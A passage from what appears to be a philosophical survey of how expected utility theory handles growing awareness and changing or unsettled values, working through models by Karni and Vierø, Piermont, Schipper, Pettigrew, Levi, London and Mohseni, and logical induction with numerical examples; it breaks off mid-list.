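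Schipper instead asks why an agent should trust its old ratios once it knows that it based them on an incomplete set of possibilities. In his example, an agent is unsure which probabilities to use and acts on whichever set it thinks most likely to be right. Suppose it is 90% confident that two possibilities are equally likely, and 10% confident that the first is twice as likely as the second. It then becomes aware of a further distinction. The agent considers ten ways to extend the favoured probabilities to cover this distinction and divides its 90% equally among them, giving 9% to each. It considers only one way to extend the other probabilities, which keeps the full 10%. That is now the most likely set, so the agent switches to it and its ratio changes.

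This depends heavily on the agent acting on a single favourite set. If it averaged over all the sets, it would give the first possibility about 52% before and after. The example isn't needed for Schipper's more general point that the rule suits minor discoveries better than ones that transform a person's outlook.

Philosophers disagree about reverse Bayesianism. Schipper lists Richard Bradley among its defenders and Anna Mahtani, Steele and Stefánsson among its critics. Experimenters have begun to test whether people follow it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have relaxed the original model so that a discovery can rule out states the agent used to think possible.

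### Evidence that the agent did not foresee

An agent can also become aware of a possibility and learn that it is false at the same time. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, describes a patient who may have disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. The patient couldn't have assigned a probability to C2 beforehand, because he had never heard of it.

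Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, treats the patient as if he took two steps. First he divides C's probability between the variants, perhaps giving each 1/8. Then he discards C2 and applies Bayes' rule to what is left:

P(A) = (1/2) / (7/8) = 4/7, P(B) = (1/4) / (7/8) = 2/7, P(C1) = (1/8) / (7/8) = 1/7.

A is still twice as likely as B, since the news favours neither. But the patient need not divide C equally, and depending on how he divides it, his probability for A could end up anywhere from 1/2 to 2/3. The fixed ratio between A and B still restricts his choices. If he was indifferent between an insurance policy against A and a differently priced one against B, he should remain indifferent, though he may change his mind about a policy against C.

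The rule becomes much weaker when the evidence neither contains nor excludes any whole possibility the patient had considered. Suppose the doctor instead tells the patient that he carries a gene he has never heard of, which some but not all people with each disease have. If the patient thinks that 80% of people with C carry it, but only 10% of people with A or B, his probability for C rises from 25% to 73%. If he thinks that 80% of people with A carry it, but only 10% of people with B or C, his probability for C falls to about 6%. Extended Bayesianism allows both changes, because for such evidence it requires only that whatever the agent thought impossible stays impossible. Piermont compares learning such evidence to a paradigm shift.

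Piermont considers this freedom a merit, because a rule of consistency shouldn't determine what a new idea implies. That seems right, but it also means that the rule helps least with the discoveries that matter most to the strong thesis. One example is the art collector's discovery that six people had painted his panels, which cut across every category he had used to sort them.

### Leaving room for the unknown

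In Karni and Vierø's first model, the agent always believes that its list of possibilities is complete, however many times it has been wrong before. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø 2014) corrects this by adding a catch-all consequence, "none of the above", which stands for everything the agent has not yet thought of.

They illustrate it with two drugs for the same condition. Doctors have prescribed one of them for years without finding side effects, while the other is newly approved and appears to work better. Suppose a patient gives the old drug a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure. She gives the new one a 70% chance of success, a 20% chance of failure and a 10% chance of "none of the above". If success has a utility of 1, failure 0 and the catch-all u, the expected utilities are

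old drug: 0.6; new drug: 0.7 + 0.1u.

She should take the new drug if u is above −1. If she dreads the unknown enough to put u at −3, the new drug is worth only 0.4 to her, so she should stay with the old one.

It is less clear what u measures. In Jeffrey's theory it would be an average over the ways in which "none of the above" could be true, but the patient can't list them. There might be one, infinitely many or none. Karni and Vierø interpret u as her attitude towards the unknown, such as fear or excitement, and show how to infer it from her choices. Nobody can deliver an undiscovered thing unless something new turns up, so Karni and Vierø use choices between acts that would deliver it in that case and acts that wouldn't.

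This is a good way to describe someone who already has an attitude to the unknown, but it doesn't tell the patient how much she ought to dread it. She could look at how earlier surprises with new drugs turned out. If she does, though, she will probably want different utilities for different kinds of surprise. Someone may reasonably fear a drug's unknown effects and look forward to whatever she might discover on a walling holiday, but the model assigns one utility to both. (Vierø has since worked on a version in which the unknowns can differ.)

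The patient's utility for the catch-all also doesn't bind her later. If the drug turns out to have an effect nobody foresaw, she will have to decide how much she likes that effect, and the utility she gives it may be far from −3. A discovery doesn't settle how much probability she should then give to further surprises, either. When explorers mapped an unknown region, they left less of the Earth to explore, but the discovery of the structure of DNA showed biologists how much more there was to find out. Karni and Vierø allow an agent's sense of its own ignorance to shrink, grow or stay the same.

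### How often to expect something new

In one kind of situation, an agent can work out a probability for the catch-all. In *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper (2022) considers an agent that draws objects one at a time without knowing beforehand what kinds there are, like a birdwatcher on an unfamiliar island. Although she can't bet on a species she has never heard of, she can bet that her third bird will be the same species as her first.

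Schipper uses a prediction rule from statistics and population genetics. If she has seen T birds belonging to k species, and nⱼ of them belong to species j, then

P(the next bird is a new species) = (αk + θ) / (T + θ),

P(the next bird is species j) = (nⱼ − α) / (T + θ).

A larger θ means she expected more novelty from the start, and a larger α means past novelty makes her expect more of it. Schipper works out which preferences over bets correspond to this rule, so an observer could in principle infer α and θ from her choices.

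Suppose she has seen ten birds from four species, with counts of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and that α = 0.5 and θ = 1. She gives a new species a probability of (2 + 1)/11, or about 27%. If one turns up, the ratios between her probabilities for the four familiar species stay the same, so she also follows reverse Bayesianism. Schipper notes that Dietrich, who has studied Savage's version of expected utility theory for agents with limited awareness, also considers proportional changes in probability.

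The same rule can describe novelty that never ends but keeps getting rarer. With α = 0 and θ = 1, a version that Augustus De Morgan published in 1838, the chance that the next bird is a new species after T birds is 1/(T + 1). The birdwatcher should then expect about 2.9 species among her first ten birds, 5.2 among her first hundred and 7.5 among her first thousand. With α = 0.5, the expected number grows much faster, roughly with the square root of the number of birds. An adult who thinks about her life in De Morgan's way would expect to keep meeting new things until she died, but rarely enough for expected utility theory to work well for her between those encounters.

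However, the rule assumes that every draw works in the same way, so that a familiar bird followed by a new one is as likely as a new one followed by a familiar one. This is reasonable for a fortnight on one island but much less so for a whole life, because a person who has a child, emigrates or retires has in effect moved to another island. The rule also predicts only how often she will meet something new, not how much she will like it.

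### Planning for discoveries

*An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø 2021) extends the catch-all to any finite number of periods, so that an agent can plan for many discoveries over a long time. The number of possible histories grows faster than in an ordinary tree. With two actions and one known consequence, there are 4 possible histories after one period, 38 after two and 618 after three, whereas an ordinary tree with four branches at each point would have 4, 16 and 64. Many of these histories involve consequences the agent can describe only as "whatever I will have discovered by then".

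The agent makes the best plan it can, using a forecast of its own future utility function. Vierø requires the agent's plans to be consistent looking forward but not looking back. When its awareness grows, the agent may change its plan and still think the original was right given what it was aware of at the time. On this view, the woman with the cottage can move back to town without having to think she was irrational to leave.

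This kind of consistency is related to what philosophers call a reflection principle, which requires an agent's present attitudes to match the average of the attitudes it expects to have later. Suppose the farmer thinks there is an even chance that she will soon hear something that raises her probability for a cold spring to 0.6, and that otherwise it will be 0.4. The principle then requires her probability to be 0.5 now. She can calculate this because she already knows what a cold spring is. Before she had heard of the plant disease, she could have applied the principle to it only by adjusting her probability for a catch-all.

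Reflection is harder to apply to utilities. The woman who has to retrain expects to prefer nursing if she becomes a nurse and carpentry if she becomes a carpenter. To average these later preferences, she would have to know how likely she is to choose each career, but she is still deciding which one to choose.

### Surprises about causes

Sometimes an agent knows all the relevant things but overlooks how one affects another. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) retells a story about a colonial governor in India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. Local people bred cobras for the money, many of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more of them than before.

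If the governor had given this zero probability, he could not use Bayes' rule to work out what to believe afterwards. Halpern and colleagues therefore give an agent fallback probabilities over causal models, which are sets of equations for how each variable depends on others. These probabilities apply when something happens that the agent's main beliefs had ruled out. The agent need not be conscious of them or expect to use them, since they are only the modeller's description of how it would react.

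An agent reaches what they call a steady state when the results of its best action fit its beliefs, so it has no reason to change its beliefs or its action. Their example is an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises, and the tribe never skips a day to see what would happen. If an agent does get surprised, its beliefs may still never become correct, and its behaviour may never settle, even after infinitely many rounds.

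An adult may therefore be stable only because she has stopped doing anything that could surprise her. But the model explains little about how values develop, because it takes the variables, the possible causal models and the agent's utility as given from the start. For example, when the governor discovers that people breed snakes, he still dislikes snakes as much as before.

### Values without complete worlds

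Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, proposes a more basic change. He objects to the view that a utility function should assign a number to every possible universe, described in complete detail by the best available physics. People cared about each other long before anyone knew about quantum fields, and it would be odd if they had to rebuild their values whenever physicists revised their theories.

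Demski would drop the utilities of complete worlds and keep only expectations for propositions, as the Jeffrey–Bolker framework allows. An agent could give "my sister is happy" a desirability without listing the microscopic states that would make it true. The desirabilities of different propositions would have to be coherent with one another, but they need not come from a utility function over worlds.

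He also has a mathematical reason. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if anyone ever presses a certain button and 0 if nobody does. However long it watches an unpressed button, it can't work out the utility of its actual history, but it may still be able to calculate the expected utility. Say it assigns probability 0.1 to nobody ever pressing the button and 0.9 × (1/2)ⁿ to the first press happening on day n. After three days without a press, the remaining probability of a later press is 0.9/8 = 0.1125, so the expected utility is 0.1125/(0.1125 + 0.1), or about 0.53.

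A critic answers that one can choose other probabilities for which the expectation can't be calculated either, and doubts that anyone needs utility functions like this. She accepts that changes in an agent's concepts are a real problem, but thinks Demski only hints at a solution, since he would also have to specify what language the propositions are in and how their desirabilities change with experience. She would rather define utility over everyday things such as people and use physics to fill in the details of how those things behave. Demski replies that people switch between several ways of describing the world. Someone may think about a forest as an economist in the morning and as a nature lover in the evening, and may never finish reconciling the two sets of values.

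Demski's proposal still needs a rule for awareness growth, because the Jeffrey–Bolker algebra is fixed, and an agent that forms a new concept has to add propositions to it and assign them desirabilities. But his reply to the critic gives some support to the strong thesis, since values that people never finish reconciling would not settle at any age.

### What the models leave open at every age

The models of awareness growth mostly assume that an agent maximizes expected utility at each stage, so they can't be evidence that real agents do. But they do show that expected utility theory need not break down whenever an agent develops, because an agent can satisfy the axioms before and after a discovery and keep its old utilities and probability ratios.

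They give just as little support to the weak thesis, because maturity has no role in any of them. Karni and Vierø's axioms apply in the same way to a ten-year-old who first hears that some people restore clocks for a living and to a retired engineer who first hears about shared houses. The axioms govern how the old probabilities relate to each other, but the person decides how likely the new possibility is and how much she wants it. This supports a moderate form of the strong thesis, on which the theory can apply at every stage of life but only partly governs the steps between stages.

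A defender of the weak thesis could argue that an adult should have much more guidance than a child after a typical discovery. An adult who distinguishes a thousand states and discovers one more keeps 999 independent ratios, while a child who starts with three states keeps two, and each has one new probability to choose. But the number of ratios someone keeps doesn't determine how many of her decisions will change. Even if the farmer had distinguished a thousand kinds of spring, all in fixed ratios, she would still have had to decide for herself whether the disease was likely enough to give up on apricots.

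## Decision theory when values change or are unsettled

The farmer's list of possibilities grew when she heard about the plant disease, but she valued a good apricot harvest as much as before. Sometimes an agent's values change while its list stays the same, or the agent hasn't worked out what its values are. Expected utility theory requires a utility function, so its defenders have to decide which one such an agent should use, or show that the agent had a suitable one all along.

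### A fixed utility function beneath changing tastes

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, try to do without changes of taste altogether. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. On their account, people do not want concert tickets or records for their own sake. They combine such goods with time and skill to produce what they really want, and only these products enter the utility function:

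U = U(M, Z),

where M is the appreciation of music and Z is everything else.

Someone who hears a lot of good music gets better at appreciating it. Suppose an hour of listening gives a woman one unit of appreciation at age twenty and three units at age forty. Each unit now takes her twenty minutes instead of sixty, so she consumes more of it, just as she might eat more pears if their price fell by two-thirds. Her utility function hasn't changed. Stigler and Becker call her accumulated skill "consumption capital". Heroin has the opposite effect, because each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce. A user who won't settle for much less euphoria than before therefore takes more and more heroin, even though he gets less euphoria from it.

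If this worked for every apparent change of taste, a single utility function could cover a whole life. But Stigler and Becker offer it as a working hypothesis that nobody can prove directly. Their main argument is that economists who explain behaviour by a change of taste tend to stop investigating, while those who don't keep looking for differences in prices and incomes. This is a good reason to try the hypothesis, but hardly evidence that tastes stay the same. An economist who may also choose which skills and products to include can fit almost any behaviour, which is the old problem of a utility function wide enough to fit anything. The hypothesis doesn't help the weak thesis either, because it implies that a five-year-old already has an adult's utility function and lacks only the skill to satisfy it.

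In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) accepts this kind of explanation for simple cases. If he likes lemon sorbet at the start of the week and dark chocolate ice cream at the end, he should order chocolate on Monday for delivery on Friday. He wants enjoyment on both days, and only its source changes. His harder case is Aneri, who must choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and she expects police work to make her value conformity much more.

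It is hard to find anything Aneri would want equally throughout. The most natural candidate is being in situations she approves of at the time. But then she ought to take any job that would change her enough to be pleased with it, however much she dislikes the idea now. Pettigrew adds the case of a novelist who badly wants to have written a book, but only until she finishes it. She never has what she wants at the time she wants it, yet it seems reasonable for her to write the book.

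### Learning what one likes

An agent may have a fixed utility function but not know what it is. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot proposed that such an agent could learn its own utilities by Bayes' rule, as it would learn anything else.

For example, a student is sure that a job in finance would be worth 6 to her. She thinks a government job is equally likely to be worth 8 or 2, depending on a taste she has never had a chance to test. Its expected utility is 5, so she plans to go into finance. Then she spends a summer in a ministry and enjoys it. If she had a 90% chance of enjoying the summer with the taste and a 30% chance without it, her probability of having the taste rises to

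0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75,

and the expected utility of a government job rises to 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5. She changes her plans, although her tastes are the same as before the summer.

Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, describes a similar student who learns about her taste in careers until some year of her degree, after which her utility function stays fixed and only her beliefs change. Her case fits the weak thesis, except that she conforms to expected utility theory even while she is still learning. Duraj treats learning about a fixed taste as a special case of a model in which the utility function evolves. An observer who sees choices at only one time can't tell the two apart. Given enough choices over several periods, the observer could determine when a student finished learning her taste and which of two students learned faster. The data would have to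 include how often she chose each option from many different sets, after each possible history, which is more than anyone could collect about one person's life.

The student must also know from the start which tastes she might turn out to have and how likely each one is. The summer in the ministry might also have created her taste for government work rather than revealed it. If so, 0.75 is the answer to the wrong question, because before the summer she had no taste to be right or wrong about.

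### Planning for a change of taste

An agent that expects its tastes to change can try to plan for the change. The economist Robert Strotz raised the problem of how to do this in 1955, and Peter Hammond later distinguished naive from sophisticated planners. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended another way of planning, which he called resolute choice.

One of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, shows how they differ. His pension scheme offers to send a tenth of his payments to effective charities after he retires, and he can't reverse the decision once he agrees. He likes the idea now but knows that when he retires he will want the money to go to his children. Suppose he is forty and can either pay a fee to agree now or wait and decide at retirement for free. At forty, he gives the money going to charity a utility of 10, or 9 if he has paid the fee, and gives the money going to his children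 a utility of 4. At retirement, these utilities will be 4, 3 and 10.

| Fernando's way of choosing | At forty | At retirement | Utility by his tastes at forty | Utility by his tastes at retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Waits, expecting to give to charity | Gives to his children | 4 | 10 |
| Sophisticated | Pays the fee and commits himself | Has no choice left, and charity gets the money | 9 | 3 |
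| Resolute | Waits, having resolved to give to charity | Gives to charity | 10 | 4 |

If Fernando is naive, he goes wrong at forty only because he has a false belief about what he will do later. If he could not have foreseen the change, he made no mistake, and his case is like that of the woman who moved to the cottage. If he is sophisticated, he reasons backwards from retirement, sees that waiting would lead to an outcome he now values at 4, and pays to avoid it. He follows expected utility theory at every point, but treats his retired self as another person whose actions he can predict but not control.

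Fernando does better by both sets of tastes if he is resolute than if he is sophisticated, because he saves the fee. But to be resolute, he must choose an option worth 4 to him at retirement over one worth 10. This conflicts with expected utility theory, unless he also values keeping his resolutions. If he does, the numbers in the table are wrong, and a sophisticated Fernando would have foreseen that he could trust himself.

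Whether a resolution should bind a later self seems to depend on who made it. Hardly anyone thinks that a man of thirty should drive trains because he resolved to at seven. A defender of the weak thesis might say that adults' resolutions have an authority that children's lack, and that this is part of what growing up means. That is plausible, but the reason for the difference has to come from outside the theory, since the boy's preferences about trains may have been consistent. All three ways of planning also concern tastes that the planner can already describe.

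### Rationality at a moment

Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss have defended time-slice rationality, the view that what it is rational for a person to do depends only on their state of mind at the time. On this view, Fernando at forty and Fernando at retirement are like two people who disagree about where some money should go. Both can be entirely rational, and neither has to defer to the other.

Expected utility theory can then apply in full whenever an agent has complete and coherent preferences. The woman who traded cakes outside the bakery lost pennies, but she was no more irrational than two neighbours who each pay to move the same fence. Children may have more gaps in their preferences than adults at any moment, so the weak thesis could still be true as a claim about those gaps.

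On the time-slice view, expected utility theory no longer covers how agents develop. This matters less for beliefs, because a defender can say that a person should always believe what her present evidence supports. Her beliefs will then usually change sensibly, even without a rule connecting one day with the next. Values have no agreed counterpart to evidence. Pettigrew describes a woman, Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician and then abruptly stopped caring about the emotional side of life and took up particle physics. On the time-slice view, her change of values is neither rational nor irrational. Ammann complained that expected utility theory gives only a static picture of agents, and those who defend the theory this way accept that description.

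The view also has some trouble with choices that take time. A woman who spends a month deciding whether to become a nurse or a carpenter has to rely on what she concluded in the first week. If her earlier judgments have no authority over her, it isn't obvious why she shouldn't start deliberating again every morning. She can treat her memory of reaching a conclusion as present evidence that it was a good one, but this works only if her standards have stayed much the same.

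### Weighing present and later selves

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if, in Pettigrew's summary, it changes our values. Pettigrew spent more than a decade unable to decide whether to adopt a child. He valued time with his friends and had watched some of them become parents and start to value time with their children more.

His solution is to treat a person as a group. He argues that he should see himself as what Pettigrew calls a "corporate entity", made up of selves at different times with different values, and decide on behalf of all of them. Each self i has a utility function uᵢ and a weight αᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The value of an option is then

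V = Σ P(s) × [α₁u₁(s) + α₂u₂(s) + …], summed over the states s that the option might lead to.

The probabilities are those of the present self. Pettigrew argues that all the selves want true beliefs, so the present self can use its best estimate without wronging the others. Their values don't give them a shared aim in this way, so each self can object if the decision ignores its values.

Suppose a man of thirty can join a touring band or train as an archivist. The band is worth 10 to him now, but he expects touring to turn him into someone who wants quiet, to whom that life will be worth only 2. The archive is worth 4 to him now, and would make him into someone to whom it was worth 9. If his present self has weight w and his later self has weight 1 − w, then

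V(band) = 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w,

V(archive) = 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w.

The band has the higher weighted value only if 13w is greater than 7, so his present self needs a weight above 7/13, or about 0.54. With equal weights, the archive is worth 6.5 and the band 6, so he should choose the archive. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that touring will leave his values as they are, the band is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 to his later self on average. With equal weights, the band is then worth 7.2 and the archive 6.5, so he should choose the band.

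Pettigrew keeps the formula of expected utility theory, and the agent's preferences at any one time can satisfy its axioms. But what the agent should choose depends heavily on the weights, which the axioms don't supply.

The weights could depend on how closely the selves are connected. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, holds that psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves come in degrees, and that the moral weight of identity varies with their strength. A man might therefore give less weight to a later self who shares few of his memories and concerns. If touring would change him more than the archive would, he might give his later self a weight of 0.3 if he tours and 0.5 if he doesn't. The band then has the higher value, 7.6 to 6.5. Oddly, the more a choice changes him, the less his later unhappiness with it counts against it.

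He could also consult his preferences about what kind of person to be. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values seriousness above everything but wishes he cared a little more for frivolity. That wish gives him a reason to spend time with a frivolous friend. But higher-order preferences like this may change too, and then he has to decide which of them to use. It is also unclear why they should prevail, since Giang could resolve the conflict just as well by giving up his wish to be different.

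A weight means little until the man has put both selves' utilities on a common scale. The traveller's choices stayed the same whether Cardiff had a utility of 1 or 5, and for the same reason the later self's utilities of 2 and 9 could be 4 and 18. With these numbers, the rule favours the band only if w is more than 0.7. Pettigrew gives a chapter to ways of comparing utilities between selves. The man needs one of them before he can use the rule, and neither self's preferences determine which.

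Pettigrew also accepts that his rule can give different answers depending on how finely one describes the outcomes. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move to a village where the water is either hard or soft, and she will never find out which. Her current self gives moving a utility of 2 either way, and both her current and later selves give staying a utility of 3. If she moves, she will get used to the village's water, and so will come to value living with that kind at 6 and living with the other kind at −2. If the outcome is described only as "she moves", her later self, who still thinks hard and soft water equally likely, values it at 2. With equal weights on the two selves, moving has a utility of 2, so she should stay. If the description also specifies the water, her later self values what she actually has at 6. Moving then has a utility of 4, so she should go.

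His remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. This is a demanding version of what Savage asked for, because the agent must list considerations that don't yet matter to her and may not have occurred to her. The rule therefore extends expected utility theory to foreseen changes of value at any age, but not to changes that come from new considerations.

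### Choosing before a conflict of values is resolved

People often have to act while they are still unsure how their present values fit together. According to London and Mohseni's *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), the philosopher Isaac Levi thought this could happen because a person has not had time to reconcile her values, or because there is no uniquely correct trade-off between them. London and Mohseni add that some trade-offs may be possible but morally wrong, as Kantians think it is wrong to put a price on a person.

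In Levi's theory, an agent whose values conflict considers every way of weighting them and keeps only the options that come out best under at least one. If several remain, she can use further values to choose among them. For example, a widow of eighty might care about independence and safety, not know how to weigh them, and use cost only to choose among the options that remain.

| | Independence | Safety | Weekly cost |
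|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in her own house | 10 | 2 | £300 |
| Move to a care home | 2 | 10 | £1,200 |
| Move in with her son | 5 | 5 | £0 |

If safety has weight w and independence has weight 1 − w, her house scores 10 − 8w, the care home scores 2 + 8w and her son's home always scores 5. Whatever w is, either her house or the care home scores at least 6, so she rules out her son's home, even though neither of the others beats it on both values. Her house is cheaper than the care home, so she stays there.

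Now suppose the care home has no vacancies. Her son's home beats her own house if w is more than 5/8, so both options remain, and she moves in with her son because living there is free. Whether the care home is available changes her choice between the other two, even though she would not choose the care home itself. No single utility function could produce this pattern, although every weighting she considers is an ordinary utility function.

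Levi's theory uses expected utility but allows an agent to have more than one utility function. It suits adults with settled but conflicting values, as well as young people whose values are still forming, so it doesn't equate maturity with reaching a single ranking. But on London and Mohseni's reading, Levi understood inquiry into one's values as a search for their relative weights. This leaves out the possibility that the widow's idea of independence itself becomes clearer.

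### The value of refining one's values

London and Mohseni try to include this possibility in decision theory. They illustrate it with an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both want it. At first, each thinks only of sharing the orange or fighting over it. Then they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one way of sharing gives both what they want.

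The formal version uses the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, in which acts are propositions. Suppose an agent can do A and has not considered that there are two ways of doing it, B₁ and B₂. A refinement replaces A in her list of options with "A and B₁" and "A and B₂". She doesn't know beforehand what utilities u₁ and u₂ she will give these, or what probabilities p₁ and p₂, but she has expectations about them. London and Mohseni require these expectations to satisfy a refinement reflection principle:

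U(A) now = the expected value of (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂) / (p₁ + p₂).

The fraction is the utility she will give A as a whole once she has thought about it. It may turn out higher or lower than her present utility for A, but she must not expect it to move in either direction. Unlike reverse Bayesianism, the principle allows the ratios between her old probabilities to change.

Their theorem concerns an agent that refines one of its best options, A, at no cost. If the agent obeys the reflection principle and is uncertain enough about the result to assign probability zero to an exact tie between u₁ and u₂, then the expected utility of its best option after refinement is strictly greater than the utility of its best option before. The proof is that before refining, the agent gets an average of the two ways of doing A, while afterwards it can pick the better one, which is better than the average unless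 the two are equal. I. J. Good's theorem that free information can't lower expected utility works in much the same way.

For example, a woman plans to visit her father on Saturday, which has a utility of 6, instead of going hiking, which has a utility of 5. She hasn't thought about what they will do, and would be equally likely to cook at his house or take him out. She expects that thinking about it will lead to one of two results, each with a probability of 1/2. (The theorem requires a continuous range of results, but two are enough to show how it works.)

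| | Cook at his house | Take him out | A visit on average | Her best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She finds that the visit matters more than she thought | 12 | 6 | 9 | Cook, 12 |
| She finds that it matters less | 4 | 2 | 3 | Hike, 5 |

The averages of 9 and 3 have an expected value of 6, which equals her present utility for the visit, so she satisfies the reflection principle. After she has thought about it, her best option has an expected utility of (12 + 5)/2 = 8.5, so she expects to gain 2.5 by thinking first.

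Part of this gain depends on her being able to choose between the two kinds of visit. If the visits differed instead in whether her father was in a good or bad mood, she could not choose the good mood. She would visit him when his mood was good and hike when it was bad, for an expected utility of (9 + 5)/2 = 7, and the gain would be only 1. Many of the things people discover about a marriage or a career are, like the father's mood, largely outside their control.

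In one passage, London and Mohseni define the expected utility of an act as the act's probability multiplied by its utility, and they use this to define the value of refinement. An agent shouldn't maximize that quantity. Suppose a visit has a utility of 10, a hike has a utility of 9, and each has a probability of 1/2. The products are 5 and 4.5. Splitting the visit into two equally likely kinds, with utilities of 12 and 8, gives products of 3 and 2. The best product is now the hike's 4.5, down from 5, so the agent would seem to lose by discovering an act with a utility of 12. But the theorem and its proof compare utilities without multiplying them by the acts' probabilities, so the result doesn't depend on this definition.

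Refinement can also help with conflicts like the widow's. Suppose she realizes that "stay in her own house" includes letting a room to a student nurse. She would value this at 11 for independence, because she likes company on her own terms, and 10 for safety. This option does at least as well as every other on both values, so she no longer needs to weigh them against each other. London and Mohseni prove that refinement has some chance of resolving a conflict in this way if the agent's uncertainty allows for such an option, but they don't claim that it usually will.

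Thinking takes time, so London and Mohseni also consider refinements that each impose a fixed loss on the agent. If the expected gain shrinks toward zero with each refinement, the agent should continue only while the gain outweighs that loss. This suggests how an adult could have settled values without having finished working them out: she stopped because further thought about groceries or holidays would no longer be worth the effort. A divorce at seventy could make it worthwhile again. But they assume rather than derive that the gains shrink, and nothing in the theorem links the stopping point to growing up.

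They extend the model to new options by letting the agent refine a catch-all act. The agent then needs a present utility for the catch-all that matches the expected utility of whatever it will find. It has no more basis for this number than the patient had for hers.

The reflection principle also limits which changes of value the theorem covers. The principle is reasonable when an agent is clarifying what it already cares about. If the woman were confident that thinking about Saturday would make the visit seem less important, she should give it less weight now, just as someone who expects to find evidence against a rumour should already doubt it. But Fernando expects his values to drift, so that he cares more about his children's inheritance when he retires, and this doesn't oblige him to care more about it at forty. If a month of reflection would bring the change forward, he would end up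 choosing an option worth 10 by his new values but only 4 by his present ones, when he could have had an option worth 10 by his present values.

London and Mohseni set such cases aside. They distinguish their results from the problems that transformative experiences raise, and say that refinement makes the commitments an agent already endorses more precise. The theorem shows that expected utility theory can recommend refinement, at any age, to an agent that meets the theorem's assumptions. But an agent can't use the theorem to determine which kind of development it is going through. If Fernando spends a month at sixty thinking about his will, and decides that doing good with his money had always included looking after his family, he might find it hard to tell whether he has refined his values or started to drift early.

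## Learning theory: coherence reached in the limit

London and Mohseni's agent stops refining its values once further thought is no longer worthwhile. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how agents improve with experience, often concerns agents that keep learning forever, and it is less clear what it would mean for them to mature. Such an agent's beliefs and choices might satisfy the axioms after some date, or they might get closer and closer without ever satisfying them. Two theories of limited reasoners guarantee this gradual approach but don't give a date after which the axioms are satisfied.

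### Why limited thinkers are incoherent at any age

Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. If A implies B, an agent must be at least as confident of B as of A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because the first claim cannot be true while the second is false. A coherent agent must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Logical Induction* to explain why they want a different standard for reasoners with limited time.

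A woman who hasn't calculated the digit sensibly gives "it is a 7" a probability of about 10%. This violates the rule whether she is ten or sixty, and anyone who has looked the digit up can win money from her. But she violates it because she lacks computing time, so her case supports Ammann's complaint about idealization more than Ammann's claim about development.

### A market in mathematical claims

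Garrabrant and colleagues model a reasoner's beliefs as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner posts a price for each share and must buy or sell at that price, so a price of 30 cents amounts to a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes proofs, as mathematicians might add them to a database. Traders place orders based on the prices. Each trader is a strategy that a computer can work out efficiently, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

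A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are unlimited. For example, suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent $5 by then, which is the most it ever had at risk. Its ten shares are now worth $10, and it gains another 50 cents every day afterwards, so it is $500 up by day 1,000.

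A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit. This standard is much weaker than the ban on money pumps, since a logical inductor may lose money to a clever trader for a very long time, as long as its total losses stay below some limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the standard. Roughly, the program combines the strategies of a growing list of traders and each day looks for prices at which the combined strategy would not trade.

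Two theorems describe what happens as the days go on. The first is that every statement's price converges to a fixed value. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 20 cents on each swing. Endless swings would give the trader unlimited profit, so the swings have to stop.

The second theorem says that the prices converge to values that obey the laws of probability. Suppose two statements can't both be true, and their prices converge to 30 and 40 cents, while the price of "one or the other" converges to 80. A trader could sell the combined share for 80 cents and buy the two separate shares for 70. The payout it owes on the combined share always equals the payout it collects on the separate ones, so it could make 10 cents a day forever. A logical inductor must eventually close this gap.

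A reasoner that becomes coherent in the limit need not be coherent by any particular date. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that such a reasoner could be certain, until it had run some program, both that the output would be 0 and that it would be 1. Their own reasoning program breaks the rules of probability every day, because it gives a probability above zero to only finitely many statements. It therefore gives almost every statement and its negation a probability of zero each, although the two should add up to 1.

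### From beliefs to choices

Logical induction is a theory of belief, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that their program doesn't make decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, carry the idea over to choice. Their agent faces one decision after another. In each round it picks an option, estimates the reward it will get and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A rational agent, in their sense, meets two conditions:

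- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent keeps testing it by doing what it recommends, and in these tests the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

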